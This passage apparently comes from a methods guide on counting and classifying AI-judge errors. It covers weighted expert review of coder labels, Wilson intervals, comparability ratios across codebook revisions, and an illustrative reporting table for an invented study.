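If an expert reviews only the errors on which two coders disagree, a count from those cases will reflect errors that are difficult to label and miss the mistakes that both coders made. A better design is to have the expert review all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements, and then to weight each reviewed case by the inverse of its chance of selection.

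Suppose that two coders label 1,000 errors and disagree on 100. An expert reviews all 100 disagreements and a random 90 of the 900 agreements:

| | Errors | Reviewed | Weight | Expert says yes | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coders disagree | 100 | 100 | 1 | 40 | 40 |
| Coders agree | 900 | 90 | 10 | 9 | 90 |
| **All** | **1,000** | **190** | | **49** | **130** |

The category's share is 13% with weights and would be 26% (49/190) without them. The interval is wide, from about 8% to 18%, because each of the nine cases in the second row stands for ten errors. If the expert had reviewed no agreements, weighting could not have recovered the 90 errors those nine cases represent.

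This design discards the coders' own labels. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) keeps them by applying DSL twice. The method uses the expert's labels to correct the ordinary coders' labels, then uses the corrected labels to correct the model's. In simulations and on Wikipedia comments, this reduced the typical error by 10% to 17% compared with using only the expert's labels, as long as the ordinary coders' labels contained useful information. The method treats the expert's decision as correct, so it does not clarify ambiguous categories.

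### Intervals for rare categories

The usual margin of error, 1.96 times the standard error, works badly for small counts. If 2 of 100 errors belong to a category, it gives an interval from −0.7% to 4.7%. If none do, it gives 0% to 0%, even though a sample of 100 errors can't prove that this kind never happens. The Wilson interval, which Arawjo recommends for a single share, gives 0.6% to 7.0% for two errors and 0% to 3.7% for none.

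*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that both the usual margin of error and bootstrap intervals perform poorly in small evaluations, and Arawjo advises against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 cases. Errors on the same task also tend to resemble one another. Ten errors from one confusing task provide less information than ten from different tasks, so an interval that treats the errors as independent will be too narrow.

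Comparing two judges on many categories makes a false difference more likely. If the judges are identical and a researcher tests seven independent categories at the usual 5% level, there is about a 30% chance that at least one category will appear to differ. The researcher can correct for the number of tests, or name the one or two categories of interest before looking at the labels.

### When the codebook changes

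A new codebook can change a count even if the judge has not changed. Health statisticians face this problem whenever the International Classification of Diseases is revised. The United States moved from the ninth revision to the tenth with deaths in 1999. To measure the effect, statisticians coded a large set of death certificates from 1996 under both revisions, according to the CDC's *ICD9 ICD10 comparability file documentation*. They then calculated a comparability ratio for each cause of death:

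$$\text{comparability ratio} = \frac{\text{deaths assigned to the cause under the new revision}}{\text{deaths assigned to it under the old revision}}$$

Because the same deaths are counted under both classifications, any difference comes from the classification. A table from the State of Michigan lists ratios of 0.99 for heart disease, 1.55 for Alzheimer's disease and 0.70 for pneumonia and influenza. Someone who compared the raw figures for 1998 and 1999 could have mistaken the change in classification for a sharp rise in deaths from Alzheimer's and a sharp fall in deaths from pneumonia and influenza. Multiplying the 1998 figure for each cause by its ratio makes it comparable with later figures.

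The ratio doesn't show why a count changed, so researchers also need to read the definitions. The ratio for falls was 0.84, which the National Safety Council's *Technical Appendix Introduction* attributes mainly to an old code for fractures of unspecified cause. The old revision counted these fractures as falls, and the new one has no similar code among falls.

The same method works for judge errors. Suppose coders label 200 errors under both versions of a codebook, and "overlooked a condition" applies to 40 under the old version and 30 under the new one, a ratio of 0.75. A team counted 80 such errors last quarter with the old codebook and 66 this quarter with the new one. Multiplying last quarter's count by 0.75 gives a comparable figure of 60, so the errors probably increased even though the raw count fell.

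A ratio from 200 cases is uncertain, and it may not apply to every judge. The CDC warns against applying the national ratios to particular age groups, races or sexes, since these groups die of different causes. Similarly, a ratio from a lenient judge's errors could be wrong for a strict judge. If the old cases are still available, recoding all of them under the new definitions removes the need for a ratio, and this takes little human effort with a model coder.

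A team that replaces its model coder also needs to run the old and new models on the same errors before comparing counts. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) show that replacing the AI judge can change the scores even when the responses stay the same. A newer model is not necessarily better either. Of the successive upgrades they tested, only the one from the smallest Qwen3 judge to the next size brought a reliable improvement.

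### A worked reporting table

Arawjo and Fiedler both provide checklists for reporting results from AI judges. They call for the method of correction, the source of the human labels and intervals that state which uncertainty they include. A study of judge errors also has to report how it decided that the judge was wrong and what it counted. For an invented study of one judge, the design could look like this:

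| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Judge and model coder: exact model versions, prompts and settings. Codebook: version 2. |
| Runs | 10,000, of which 4,000 were faulty and 6,000 acceptable |
| Excluded beforehand | 60 runs: 35 wrong reference labels, 15 broken tasks, 10 unclear |
| Errors | 700 misses (17.5% of faulty runs) and 300 false alarms (5% of acceptable runs) |
| Unit and labels | One wrong verdict, with a separate yes or no for each category |
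| Coders | The model labelled all 1,000 errors. Two people separately labelled a random 200 misses and 100 false alarms, then agreed on final labels. |
| Correction | PPI++ for each category, except "cannot tell", which uses human labels and a Wilson interval |
| Intervals | 95%, covering uncertainty from the sampling of human labels only |

The results, with intervals in brackets, are:

| Category | Model's raw count | Corrected count | Opportunities | Errors per opportunity | Model's sensitivity, specificity | Kappa between people |
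|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misses** | | | | | | |
| Requirement not mentioned | 360 | 322 (283–361) | 4,000 | 8.1% | 0.89, 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Wrongly reported as met | 205 | 241 (206–276) | 4,000 | 6.0% | 0.79, 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Unmet requirement excused | 114 | 102 (74–129) | 4,000 | 2.5% | 0.80, 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Cannot tell | 21 | 11 (4–30) | 4,000 | 0.3% | Too few cases | 0.49 |
| **False alarms** | | | | | | |
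| No credit for an earlier step | 154 | 183 (160–206) | 1,500 | 12.2% | 0.80, 0.95 | 0.79 |

The opportunities for the last category are the acceptable runs in which the final screen does not show the completed step. This category accounts for fewer errors than "requirement not mentioned", but the judge makes this error in a larger share of the opportunities for it. Fixing the "requirement not mentioned" errors would probably remove the most errors from this set of runs. If the developer expects more tasks whose evidence appears early, getting the judge to credit earlier steps could become more valuable.

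The corrected counts do not add up to 1,000 because a verdict can have several labels or none of those listed. Estimating how many errors a repair might remove also requires the number of verdicts with each combination of labels.

The interval understates the uncertainty in the count of excused requirements. The two people's agreement before they discussed their labels was only 0.62 (kappa), and the correction treats their final labels as the truth. A different pair might have settled on a different count, and the interval does not account for that.
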